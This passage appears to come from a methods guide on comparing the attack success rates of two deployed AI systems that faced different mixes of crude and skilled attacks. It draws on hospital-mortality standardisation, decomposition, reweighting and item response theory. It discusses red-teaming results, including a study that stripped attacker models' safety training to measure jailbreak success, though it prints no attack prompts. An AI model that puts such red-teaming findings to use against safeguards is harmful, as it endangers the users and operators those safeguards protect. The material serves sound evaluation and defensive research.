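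If the attacks are independent, the variance of each standardised rate is the sum of $(w^*_k)^2\,p_{s,k}(1-p_{s,k})/n_{s,k}$ over the kinds of attack, where $n_{s,k}$ is the number of attacks of kind $k$ on system $s$. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.05-point gap then runs from about 3.6 to 6.5 points. The 1,000 skilled attacks on A contribute 87% of the gap's variance, because they make up only 10% of A's data but carry 45% of the weight. Another 1,000 skilled attacks on A would therefore narrow the interval a good deal, while another 9,000 crude ones would hardly change it.

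The size of the gap depends on the reference mix.

| Reference mix | Skilled share | System A | System B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own attacks | 10% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| Both systems' attacks, pooled | 45% | 19.1% | 14.05% | 5.05 |
| B's own attacks | 80% | 32.4% | 24.2% | 8.2 |

An operator who runs System A and is deciding whether to switch to B needs the first row, provided that the same attackers would stay. An operator who runs B and wants to know what A would have let through needs the last row. A buyer who has a forecast of the mix of attacks should use it instead. For example, if they expect 3% of attacks to be skilled, the rates are 3.1% for A and 1.9% for B.

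The pooled mix is the usual choice, but nobody faces that mix, and it depends on how many attacks each system received. If B had received ten times as many attacks in the same proportions, the pooled mix would be 74% skilled and the gap would be 7.6 points, even though neither system had changed.

In this example, the choice of mix changes only the size of B's lead, because B is better against both kinds of attack. But if 5% of crude attacks had succeeded on B, A would have the lower overall rate when fewer than about 23% of the attacks were skilled, and B would when more were. An evaluator who chose the reference mix after seeing the results could then choose which system came out ahead. It's therefore best to set the mix beforehand and to publish the rates for each kind of attack, so that readers can apply a mix of their own.

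An evaluator who wants a ratio faces a similar choice. Under the pooled mix, A's rate is 19.1/14.05 = 1.36 times B's. A's rate is twice B's for crude attacks and 1.33 times B's for skilled ones, so the average of these ratios, with the same weights, is 1.7. Keiding and Clayton trace this distinction between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios to the statistician George Udny Yule's work of 1934. The ratio of averages is the relevant one for counting incidents, because skilled attacks account for most of the successes.

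### Indirect standardisation

*Indirect standardisation* keeps each system's own mix of attacks and compares the number that succeeded with the number expected to succeed against a standard system. To get the expected number, the evaluator multiplies the standard success rate for each kind of attack by the number of attacks of that kind on the system, then adds up the results. The standardised ratio is the observed number of successes divided by the expected number. A ratio above 1 means that the system did worse than the standard on the attacks it received.

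For A and B, the standard rates can come from the pooled data, in which 200 of 11,000 crude attacks (1.8%) and 2,800 of 9,000 skilled attacks (31.1%) succeeded.

| | Observed successes | Expected successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 580 | 474.7 | 1.22 |
| System B | 2,420 | 2,525.3 | 0.96 |

This method needs less data than the direct one. For each system, the evaluator needs the number of attacks of each kind but only the total number of successes, so having few cases of one kind does little harm to the comparison. The method also suits the narrower question of how well a system handles the attacks it actually faces. *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance* points out that direct standardisation may base a medical centre's assessment on patients it is unlikely to treat, whereas the indirect method uses the centre's results for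 its own patients.

Dividing A's ratio by B's doesn't give a fair comparison, because each ratio is weighted by that system's own mix of attacks, which was nine-tenths crude for A and four-fifths skilled for B. The division suggests that A is 1.22/0.96 = 1.27 times as vulnerable as B. But skilled attacks succeed 1.33 times as often against A as against B, and crude ones twice as often, so applying the same mix to both systems can't give a figure below 1.33. The standard for skilled attacks also comes mostly from B, which received 8,000 of the 9,000, and this pulls B's ratio towards 1.

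*Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) recounts that Yule saw the problem in 1934 and wrote that the indirect method "is not fully a method of standardization at all". The paper lists five properties that a fair measure of hospital mortality should have, such as giving equal scores to hospitals with equal death rates in every group of patients. The standardised ratio has two of the five when the standard rates come from outside data, and none when they come from the hospitals being compared.

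One of the missing properties is that a hospital with lower death rates in every group should always score better. With only two systems and pooled standard rates, as in the table above, a system that is better against every kind of attack always gets the lower ratio, but with an outside standard it may not. Suppose the standard rates come from a third system, on which 6% of crude attacks and 30% of skilled attacks succeed. The expected numbers are then 840 for A and 2,520 for B, and the ratios are 0.69 and 0.96. A now looks clearly better than B, although the attack results are the same and B is still better against both kinds of attack.

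Even identical systems can get very different ratios. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two hospitals. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, compared with national rates of 6% and 2%. The hospital that admits 20% of its patients urgently scores 136, on a scale where 100 is the standard, while the one that admits 80% urgently scores 61. Direct standardisation gives them equal scores.

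The ratios can be compared if the systems received the same mix of attacks, or if the success rates against each system are a constant multiple of the standard rates. Small departures from these conditions may not matter much. When Pouw and colleagues recalculated the ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the national average share of urgent admissions, the ratios changed by between −2.6% and 5.5%, and no hospital moved into or out of the groups that were significantly better or worse than expected. But when they adjusted the mix of patients' other illnesses, one hospital's ratio rose from 95 to 123 and it dropped from 23rd place to 57th. The hospitals' urgent shares ranged from 38% to 76%, while the share of skilled attacks was 10% for A and 80% for B. Because that gap is wider, the small effect of adjusting for urgency may not extend to attacks.

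### How adjusted hospital comparisons have failed

Comparing hospitals is the best precedent for comparing deployed AI systems. Sicker patients choose or are sent to particular hospitals, much as better attackers choose particular targets. For years, several countries have published hospital death rates adjusted for differences between patients. In some cases, the adjustment made the comparison worse.

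Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, describe how this can happen. Two imaginary hospitals each admit 7,000 patients with the same illnesses, and 1,500 die in each. The first hospital records its patients' other illnesses fully, and the second records them poorly. The second hospital's patients therefore look healthier than they are, and its expected number of deaths falls from 1,500 to 743. The adjusted ratios are 100 and 202, which makes the second hospital seem twice as deadly as the first, although the unadjusted comparison correctly showed no difference.

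The underlying mistake, called the *constant risk fallacy*, is to assume that a recorded feature carries the same risk everywhere. The risk can differ because the feature is poorly recorded or because the same label covers different people. For example, emergency patients are usually very ill, so a hospital that admits many people with minor injuries as emergencies gets credit for severe cases it never treated.

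Mohammed and colleagues found signs of both problems in data from four English hospitals with published ratios between 88 and about 140. The hospital with the lowest ratio recorded the most additional illnesses per patient. Emergency admission raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the national model allowed for, depending on the hospital and year. Real differences in care could also produce this pattern, and no statistical test can separate the explanations, so the researchers looked for the cause in the hospitals' coding and admission practices.

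It is less clear how much damage this does in general. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that leaving out patients' other illnesses changed the ratio by more than five points in only 16% of hospital trusts. Individual errors can still be embarrassing. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* recounts that a 2009 guide based on mortality data listed Mid Staffordshire among England's most improved hospital trusts at about the time the regulator was calling it "appalling".

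Before adjusting for a feature, Mohammed and colleagues suggest checking whether its recorded value would stay the same if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age and sex pass this test, but the number of recorded illnesses fails. For attacks, the equivalent test is whether the same attacker, sending the same first message, would get the same label on the other system. A label passes if one independent classifier assigns it to both systems' first messages, but not if it comes from each system's own filter. Conversation length also fails, because attackers write more messages when a system refuses often.

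Direct standardisation has the same problem. Suppose that two identical systems each receive 5,000 crude attacks, of which 2% succeed, and 5,000 skilled attacks, of which 40% succeed. All the attacks on the first system are labelled correctly, but half of the skilled attacks on the second are labelled as crude. The success rate for attacks labelled crude on the second system is then 14.7%. With a reference mix of half crude and half skilled attacks, the standardised success rate is 21% for the first system and 27.3% for the second.

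Another objection to adjusted death rates is that most hospital deaths are not the hospital's fault, so the rates can obscure differences in preventable deaths. Girling, Hofer and colleagues (2012), in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, modelled how well a high adjusted ratio identifies hospitals with many preventable deaths. If 6% of hospital deaths are preventable, at most 9% of the hospitals in the worst 2.5% by adjusted ratio are also in the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. This objection applies less strongly to attacks, because a successful attack is by definition a failure of the target system. In both cases, though, it is risky to attribute all the variation that adjustment leaves unexplained to quality, when some of it may come from the patients or the attackers.

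When a single system's ratio of observed to expected successes changes over time, it helps to look at the two numbers separately. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) plots observed and expected deaths separately for a hospital trust whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118. For an AI system, a rise in observed successes is a reason to look at the system or its attackers. If only the expected number has fallen, somebody may have changed how attacks are labelled.

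### Splitting the gap into mix and systems

Standardisation removes the effect of the mix. An evaluator may also want to know how large that effect was, for example to explain to a manager why the raw figures pointed the wrong way. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this in 1955. It splits the difference between two rates into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates within each kind:

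$$R_B - R_A = \sum_k (w_{B,k}-w_{A,k})\,\frac{p_{A,k}+p_{B,k}}{2} + \sum_k \frac{w_{A,k}+w_{B,k}}{2}\,(p_{B,k}-p_{A,k}).$$

B's raw rate is 18.4 points above A's. The share of skilled attacks is 70 points higher on B, and they succeed 35% of the time on average over the two systems, which adds 24.5 points. The share of crude attacks is 70 points lower, and they succeed 1.5% of the time on average, which takes off 1.05. The mix therefore accounts for 23.45 points. The second sum is 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−10) = −5.05 points, which is B's real advantage. (It equals the gap under the pooled mix because the two systems received the same number of attacks.)

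The averages in the formula are a convention. One could instead change the mix first and then the system. Sending B's mix to System A raises the success rate of attacks from 5.8% to 32.4%, an increase of 26.6 points, and replacing A with B then lowers it by 8.2 points to 24.2%. In the opposite order, changing the system subtracts 1.9 points and changing the mix adds 20.3. Kitagawa's figures lie exactly halfway between these two results. All three splits are arithmetically correct. They differ because B's advantage is larger against skilled attacks, so changing the system lowers the rate more when more of the attacks are skilled.

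The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the approach to any number of factors and populations. It also warns against confusing this analysis with regression, because a factor that strongly affects the outcome explains none of the difference between two groups if both have it equally.

### Comparing on a shared distribution

Kitagawa's split uses A's success rate for every kind of attack that B received, and B's rate for every kind that A received. When attacks have many recorded features, only one of the systems will have received some kinds. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) deals with this by comparing two settings only where they resemble each other.

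The method is meant for a single prediction model that performs worse in a new place than where it was trained. In the main example, a model is trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people have a job, and its accuracy drops from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. The drop could come from a different mix of people or from a different relation between people's features and employment.

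Call the two settings A and B. Let $r_A(x)$ and $r_B(x)$ be the error rates in each setting for cases with features $x$, and let $E_A$, $E_B$ and $E_S$ stand for averages over A's cases, B's cases and a *shared distribution* $S$. The difference between the overall rates is then

$$R_B - R_A = \big(E_S[r_A]-E_A[r_A]\big) + E_S[r_B-r_A] + \big(E_B[r_B]-E_S[r_B]\big).$$

The first term moves from A's mix to the shared mix while keeping A's rates. The second changes the rates while keeping the shared mix. The third moves from the shared mix to B's mix with B's rates. If $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ are the shares of each setting's cases that have features $x$, Cai and colleagues define the shared distribution by

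$$s(x) \propto \frac{f_A(x)\,f_B(x)}{f_A(x)+f_B(x)},$$

which is large where both settings have many cases and zero where either has none.

Now let A and B be the two AI systems, with successful attacks in place of errors. The shared mix is 64.8% crude and 35.2% skilled. On this mix, 15.4% of attacks succeed against A and 11.2% against B. The three terms are +9.6, −4.2 and +13.0 points, which add up to the raw gap of 18.4. B's advantage of 4.2 points is a little smaller than under the pooled mix because the shared mix contains fewer skilled attacks. Cai and colleagues found that other sensible definitions of the shared distribution rarely changed their conclusions. The conclusion here also holds if $s(x)$ is instead proportional to the smaller of $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$, which gives B an advantage of 4.0 points.

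Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) break these terms down further in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*. They first split a change in performance into broad parts, as above, and then measure how well each variable explains the way the change varies across groups of cases. They give each variable a *Shapley value*, which is its average contribution when added to each possible set of the other variables. For attacks, this method could help show whether a difference in the mix matters mainly because of language or because of the route by which attacks arrive.

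An average can also hide a large drop in performance for one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The overall drop is small, but it could still be dangerously large for some patients. Their method tests whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount in any group above a chosen size, then looks for a few variables that could explain the fall. For Systems A and B, the same test could reveal a kind of attack against which B is worse, even though B has the lower standardised rate. The search for explanations needs care with small samples, because it keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, and a small sample may rule out few.

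### What changes when there are two systems

All three of these methods concern one model in two settings, but the formula and the weighting formulas below hold for any two collections of cases with recorded features and outcomes. The two collections must still overlap and have their features recorded in the same way.

The meaning of the middle term changes. With one model, it measures how much the relation between features and outcomes differs between two places, for whatever reason. In the employment example, Cai and colleagues deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to the middle term, which hinted that a feature was missing. When they added education and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

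With two AI systems, the evaluator hopes to interpret the middle term as a difference in robustness. The effect of an unrecorded attack feature would end up in the same term and look like a property of the system. To interpret the −4.2 points as B's advantage, the evaluator must therefore assume that attacks with the same recorded features are equally hard to resist, whichever system they reached. (The section "How much a hidden difference between attackers could change the result" shows how to test the result against failures of this assumption.) The judge must also apply the same success criteria to both systems with the same error rates, or the evaluator must first correct each system's results.

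The features must describe the attack before the system influences it. An adaptive attacker who is refused writes a cleverer second message, so the cleverness of the final message depends partly on the defences of A or B. If the evaluator adjusts for it, they remove part of the difference in robustness they wanted to measure. Recording features from the first message avoids most of this problem, though a system's reputation may still affect who attacks it.

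### Weighting when there are many features

A table of success rates is enough when there are two kinds of attack. Ten attack methods, eight languages, five routes and three lengths make 1,200 combinations, so 10,000 attacks give an average of about eight per combination. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013) faced this problem in *Direct risk standardisation*, with 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals and over 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital had some combinations with no patients.

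Weighting adjusts for the mix of attacks without using the table. The evaluator weights each attack on A by the *density ratio*, which is the frequency of such attacks in the reference mix divided by their frequency among A's attacks. The weighted average of A's outcomes then estimates A's success rate under the reference mix. With only two kinds of attack, this gives the same answer as direct standardisation. To match the pooled mix, the evaluator gives each crude attack on A a weight of 0.55/0.90 = 0.61 and each skilled one a weight of 0.45/0.10 = 4.5.

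When attacks have many features, nobody knows these densities, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The evaluator trains the classifier to guess which system an attack reached from the attack's features. Let $\pi(x)$ be the estimated probability that an attack with features $x$ reached B. If both systems received the same number of attacks, the weights for attacks on A are as follows.

| Target mix | Weight for an attack on A | Crude ($\pi$ = 0.18) | Skilled ($\pi$ = 0.89) |
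|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $1/(2(1-\pi))$ | 0.61 | 4.5 |
| B's own | $\pi/(1-\pi)$ | 0.22 | 8 |
| Shared distribution | proportional to $\pi$ | 0.18 | 0.89 |

A classifier that guesses correctly nearly every time is a problem because it means the two systems' attacks hardly resemble each other. It may also be using a feature unrelated to difficulty, such as the product's name in the prompt. The evaluator should remove such features before training the classifier.

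Large weights make the result depend heavily on a few attacks. If one attack on A has $\pi = 0.99$, its weight for the pooled mix is 50, so in a sample of 10,000, whether it succeeds changes A's rate by half a percentage point. The shared distribution avoids this because its weights are proportional to $\pi$, which can't exceed 1.

The *effective sample size* summarises how much information weighting costs:

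$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attack $i$. For A under the pooled mix, this is $10{,}000^2/(9{,}000 \times 0.61^2 + 1{,}000 \times 4.5^2)$, or about 4,235 without rounding the weights. The 10,000 attacks count as 4,235. Under B's own mix they count as only about 1,550, because eight-tenths of the weight then rests on 1,000 attacks.

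The formula ignores the outcomes, and here it somewhat overstates the effective sample size. Skilled attacks have both the largest weights and the least predictable results, so the actual margin of error for A under the pooled mix is the same as for about 3,100 unweighted attacks. An effective sample size is useful as a quick warning, but the confidence interval should be computed from the data, preferably by resampling whole attackers and retraining the classifier each time.

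### Attacks that only one system has met

*Overlap* means that both systems have received every kind of attack being compared. Weighting and standardisation both require it. Suppose that A had received 10,000 crude attacks and no skilled ones. Reweighting the crude attacks would not reveal the success rate of skilled attacks against A, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Under a mix with 45% skilled attacks, A's standardised rate could therefore lie anywhere between 1.1% and 46.1%. This range includes B's 14.05%, so it would not show which system has the lower rate.

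Software may still produce a single number when a group is missing. Nicholl and colleagues give the example of a hospital that treats no children and whose death rates for adults and the elderly are 20% higher than another hospital's. If the software leaves children out of the first hospital's sum and keeps the other weights unchanged, that hospital's standardised rate is 12 deaths per 100 admissions and the second's is 15, so the first looks 20% better. If the software scales up the remaining weights to add to 1, the first hospital's rate is 16, and it looks only 7% worse.

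A regression model estimates the missing rate by making an assumption. If A lets through crude attacks at twice B's rate, one could assume that the same ratio holds for skilled attacks, which puts A's rate at 60%. One could also assume that the ratio of the odds is constant, as a standard logistic regression does, and get 46%. The true figure in the example is 40%. Neither assumption is unreasonable, and without data on skilled attacks against A, we can't tell which is closer.

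Overlap can also be too small to help. If A had received ten skilled attacks and four had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 12% to 74%. The evaluator should then compare the systems only on attacks that both have faced in reasonable numbers, and state this restriction. If that left only crude attacks, the evaluator could conclude that B resists crude attacks better, but could not conclude anything about skilled ones. A developer who needs A's rate for skilled attacks can usually get it by testing A with them.

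Nicholl and colleagues propose a partial solution. They use a model to predict each patient's risk of death, sort patients into about ten risk categories, and apply direct standardisation to those categories. An elderly patient having planned surgery and a younger emergency patient may be in the same category if they have the same risk, so a hospital without one type of patient can still have patients in every category. Two of the eight worst hospitals under ordinary direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under this method.

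For attacks, this would mean replacing an absent kind with another kind of equal difficulty. That works only if difficulty is roughly the same for both systems. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, many pairs of models changed order between two attack routes, which suggests that it often isn't. For example, a filter may stop nearly every attack by one route but miss equally difficult ones by another. The next section discusses how to estimate difficulty.

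### Differences inside a category

Standardisation treats all attacks with the same label as interchangeable, even when the label is as broad as "skilled". Suppose the 9,000 skilled attacks in the example came from experts, who succeed 60% of the time against either A or B, and competent amateurs, who succeed 20% of the time against either.

| | Expert attacks | Amateur attacks | All skilled attacks |
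|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 300 of 500 succeed | 100 of 500 succeed | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| System B | 1,200 of 2,000 succeed | 1,200 of 6,000 succeed | 2,400 of 8,000 (30%) |

These totals are the same as in the original example. B's ten-point advantage against skilled attacks, which contributed 4.5 of the 5.05 points under the pooled mix, would then come entirely from a difference in the mix of attacks labeled skilled. The narrow confidence interval of 3.6 to 6.5 points does not reflect this possibility, because it accounts only for chance.

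Finer categories reduce the problem but leave fewer attacks in each, and eventually some categories have no attacks for one of the systems. Nicholl and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their categories of risk. Hospital rankings based on five categories had a correlation of 0.980 with those based on 25, and ten categories raised it to 0.998, so they saw little reason to go much beyond ten. An evaluator of AI systems can run a similar check by splitting the broadest labels and recalculating the gap. If B's advantage shrinks from 5 points to 3 when "skilled" is split into two categories, and to 2 when it is split into four, most of the original gap came from the broad labels, and a fifth category might well shrink it further.

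## Estimating attack difficulty and system robustness together

Standardisation requires someone to label the attacks, and a label such as "skilled" can be too broad. The results also provide evidence of each attack's difficulty. An attack that succeeds on nine systems out of ten is probably hard to resist, so the one system that stops it deserves more credit than it would for stopping an attack that never works. A statistical model can quantify this by estimating the difficulty of every attack and the robustness of every system from the same table of results.

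### One number for each attack and each system

The simplest model of this kind gives attack $k$ a difficulty $d_k$ and system $s$ a robustness $r_s$, and sets

$$P(\text{success}) = \text{logistic}(d_k - r_s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_k - r_s)}}.$$

An attack whose difficulty equals the system's robustness succeeds half the time. The *log-odds* of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are $d_k - r_s$, so B's advantage over A in log-odds is $r_B - r_A$ for every attack.

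| | Crude attacks | Skilled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% (log-odds −3.89) | 40% (−0.41) |
| System B | 1% (−4.60) | 30% (−0.85) |
| B's advantage in log-odds | 0.70 | 0.44 |

The simple model allows only one value for B's advantage, but crude and skilled attacks seem to give different values. Fitting the model to all 20,000 attacks by maximum likelihood gives 0.46, close to the skilled figure because most of the successes were skilled attacks. The model fits decently, with fitted success rates of 1.95% on A and 1.23% on B for crude attacks, and 40.5% and 29.9% for skilled ones. The observed advantage of 0.70 for crude attacks is based on only 20 successes against B, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 1.17, so even 20,000 attacks aren't enough to rule out the simple model.

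Whether B's lead is larger against skilled or crude attacks depends on the scale. B leads by 10 percentage points against skilled attacks and 1 point against crude ones, but in log-odds its lead is larger against crude attacks.

If every system has received every attack equally often, the simple model ranks the systems in the same order as their plain success rates. The two rankings can differ only when the systems have received different mixes of attacks.

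### Item response theory

Test designers use models like this to score examinations in which students answer different questions. The field is called *item response theory* (IRT). The system takes the place of the student, the attack is the question, and resisting the attack is the correct answer. The most common version adds a *discrimination* parameter $a_k$, a positive number for each attack:

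$$P(\text{success}) = \text{logistic}\big(a_k(d_k - r_s)\big).$$

When $a_k$ is large, the success rate falls steeply as robustness rises, so the attack separates systems just below its difficulty from those just above it. An attack with a small $a_k$ succeeds occasionally on systems of any robustness.

B's advantage against attack $k$ is now $a_k(r_B - r_A)$. If crude attacks have 1.6 times the discrimination of skilled ones, the model reproduces all four success rates exactly. This fit is not evidence for the model, because the model has four free parameters to match four rates and would fit any two-by-two table in which the same system is ahead in both columns.

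Two systems can stop the same number of attacks from one list and still get different robustness scores. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, makes the general point that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates under IRT. This can happen because attacks differ in discrimination. Letting through a highly discriminating attack lowers a system's score more than letting through one that hardly separates good systems from bad. Weighting attacks this way may be sensible, but a buyer who sees only the scores won't know about it, so an evaluator should also publish the percentage of attacks each system stopped.

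### Attackers and defenders as chess players

The same formula is used to rank chess players. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, each player has a strength, and the log-odds that one player beats another equal the difference between their strengths. *Elo ratings* put those strengths on a more familiar scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) uses the conversion common in chatbot rankings, which multiplies each strength by $400/\ln 10$ (about 174) and adds 1500. The paper notes that only differences between ratings are meaningful.

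An evaluator can rate attacks and systems on the same scale by treating each attempt as a game between an attack and a system. B's advantage of 0.46 is then a lead of 81 points over A, and skilled attacks rate about 610 points above crude ones. Unlike chess players, the systems never play each other, so the comparison between A and B depends entirely on attacks that both have faced, or on a chain of other systems and attacks that connects them.

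Kargi and Salinas also found that a ranking can be nearly right even when the gaps between ratings are wrong. They compared ratings from eight judge models with ratings from human votes. Depending on the judge, the correlation with the human ranking was between 0.87 and 0.98, but the average error in a model's rating was between 27.5 and 63.4 points. Their contests compared two models' answers, so these figures don't carry over directly to attacks, but errors of that size would be a large share of B's 81-point lead over A.

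A judge's errors can distort the scale for attacks too. With the judge from the earlier example (90% TPR, 1% FPR), B's apparent advantage shrinks from 0.70 to 0.40 against crude attacks but only from 0.44 to 0.41 against skilled ones. The evaluator should therefore correct for these errors before interpreting differences in discrimination.

### Why the systems need attacks in common

If A receives only crude attacks and B only skilled ones, the results establish two differences: $d_{\text{crude}} - r_A = -3.89$ and $d_{\text{skilled}} - r_B = -0.85$. Adding 5 to both $d_{\text{skilled}}$ and $r_B$ makes B far more robust relative to A, and subtracting 5 makes it far less robust, but neither changes any prediction. Even a million more attacks of the same two kinds would therefore not determine how robust B is relative to A.

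All these models have some freedom of this sort, most of it harmless. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show that an analyst can shift the whole scale, or stretch it and shrink the discriminations to match, without changing any prediction. The analyst therefore fixes a zero (for example, A's robustness) and a unit by convention. But when A and B have no attacks in common, each system and its attacks can shift separately, and setting B's position relative to A by convention would mean inventing the answer.

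Software can hide this problem. Programs often use *prior distributions* to pull their estimates towards typical values and keep them stable. Suppose the priors are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for robustness across systems and 2 for difficulty across attacks. With plenty of data, the program would estimate A's robustness at about 0.78 and B's at about 0.17, even though the data contain no information about which system is better. The program has split each log-odds between attack and system in fixed proportions, so the system with the lower raw rate still ranks first, although a buyer would see what looks like a sophisticated adjustment.

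*Linking attacks*, which both systems have received, connect the two scales. The most informative ones succeed about half the time, because in the simple model the information in one attempt is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for an attack that succeeds half the time and about 0.01 for one that succeeds 1% of the time. If A and B each received 1,000 skilled attacks, with the success rates in the example, the margin of error for B's advantage would be 0.19. With 1,000 crude attacks on each, it would be 0.76, which is larger than the advantage itself.

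An analyst can also compare Systems A and B through a third system, C, that has received both kinds of attack. The analyst compares A with C on crude attacks and C with B on skilled ones, then adds the two differences. This works only if C's robustness has the same value against both kinds of attack. Suppose C has a filter that lowers the log-odds that a crude attack succeeds by 1.5 but has no effect on skilled attacks. C then looks 1.5 units better in the comparison with A, so B's estimated lead over A is 1.5 units too large, or about three times its real size.

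### Kang's simulation of security products

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) tests how well such a model recovers a known ranking when systems have faced different attacks. One of its four simulations has eight imaginary security products and six types of attack. Only 67% of the product–attack pairs have results, with 500 trials per pair. One mediocre product faces only the three easiest types, and the best product faces the four hardest.

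Kang ranked the eight products by their average detection rates and again by a fitted IRT model with discrimination. The ranking by averages had a rank correlation of 0.809 with the true ranking, and the ranking by the fitted model had one of 1.000. In the ranking by averages, one product was out by three places, one by two and three by one, and the product that was truly third came first.

Given Kang's published parameters, the mediocre product should detect about 58% of the attacks it faced but only 31% over all six types. The best product should detect 84% of those it faced and 89% over all six. Averaging over only the attacks each product faced therefore makes the gap between them look like 26 points instead of 58.

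In a larger set of simulations, Kang varied the share of missing results and the spread of attack difficulties. The correlation between the averages and the true values fell as low as 0.24 when weaker products mostly faced easier attacks, but never below 0.77 when results were missing at random. The fitted model's correlation with the true values was at least 0.993 in all 150 combinations where weaker products mostly faced easier attacks.

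However, Kang generated all these data from the same model that was then fitted to them. The simulation therefore shows that the method works if attacks and products behave as the formula says, but, as Kang acknowledges, not that they really do. The conditions also favored the method. Every pair of product and attack type that had results had at least 100 trials. Kang also required each product to face at least two types of attack and each type to reach at least three products, so every product shared attack types with others. Real records contain many attacks that one person sent once to one system.

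### Success at each level of difficulty

An evaluator can use estimated difficulty without trusting the formula for $P$. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) measures a test item's difficulty by the average error of a population of earlier systems on that item, then plots a system's accuracy at each level of difficulty. The paper calls this plot a *system characteristic curve* and recommends comparing systems by their curves instead of their overall average accuracy.

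Their experiments concern image classifiers and tests that designers have made harder by adding difficult images. In one case, accuracy is 77% on the original mix and 69% on the harder one. Unlike the average, the curve shows how much of the drop comes from the extra hard images and how much from a change in the classifier. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues found that some networks trained on the harder sets got worse at easy images, especially when few easy ones remained. A developer who trains a new version on difficult attacks should check whether it has become less robust to easy ones.

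They also prove that one can convert a score on one mix into a score on another if the items at each difficulty level are of the same sort in both. The calculation is direct standardisation, using difficulty levels instead of kinds of attack. The condition holds if a designer draws extra hard items at random from the original pool. It usually fails if somebody wrote or picked the hard items to defeat particular systems, as happens with most attacks.

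*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach and calculates how much the mix of difficulties can change a comparison. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, let $L$ be the most that the gap between two systems can change per unit of difficulty, and let $W$ be the average distance one would have to move the items of one mix to turn it into the other. The overall gap then changes by at most $L \times W$. If crude attacks are at 0 and skilled ones at 1, B's lead over A grows from 1 to 10 points, so $L$ is 9 points. Going from 10% skilled attacks to 80% makes $W = 0.7$, so the limit is 6.3 points. B's standardised lead grows by exactly that much between the two mixes, from 1.9 to 8.2.

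Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties for 25 tests of general AI ability. In ten of them, the difficulties differed from an even spread by an average of at least a tenth of the scale. They also proved that a test with no items in some range of difficulty may miss an improvement confined to that range, however often the evaluator repeats the test. Similarly, a list of attacks with many crude prompts, a few brilliant ones and none in between could miss an improvement in robustness against competent amateurs.

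### Measuring attackers' strength separately

All these methods need links because they estimate difficulty from successes and failures against the systems. If an evaluator could measure attackers' strength some other way, that measurement would keep the difficulty estimates from shifting.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried this with language models as the attackers. They tested over 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 target models, and measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that an attacker's refusals would not be mistaken for weakness. Each pair's success rate is the share of 50 harmful requests on which at least one of up to 25 tries succeeded, under the most successful of four attack methods.

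For each target, they fitted

$$\text{log-odds of success} = k\,\delta + b, \qquad \delta = \text{logit}(\text{attacker's score}) - \text{logit}(\text{target's score}),$$

where logit converts an examination score to log-odds. Across the targets that fitted well, the median line had $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. An attacker with the same score as its target would therefore succeed on about 31% of requests. One that was ahead by one unit would succeed on 72%, and one that was behind by one unit on 7%.

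For example, suppose System A's attackers score 40% on the examination and succeed on 20% of requests, while System B's score 60% and succeed on 35%. The log-odds of a successful attack are 0.77 higher for B. But B's attackers are 0.81 units stronger, and at the median slope that difference predicts an increase of 1.40 in log-odds. After adjusting for it, B is more robust by 0.64. This comparison can be made without any attacker facing both systems, but it assumes the slope is right for both.

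Examination scores predicted attackers' success better than targets' robustness. An attacker's average success across all targets rose almost linearly with its score. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the main fit for targets. They suggest that heavy safety training explains these exceptions. An evaluator comparing robustness should therefore use examination scores only for the attackers and estimate each system's robustness from the attack results.

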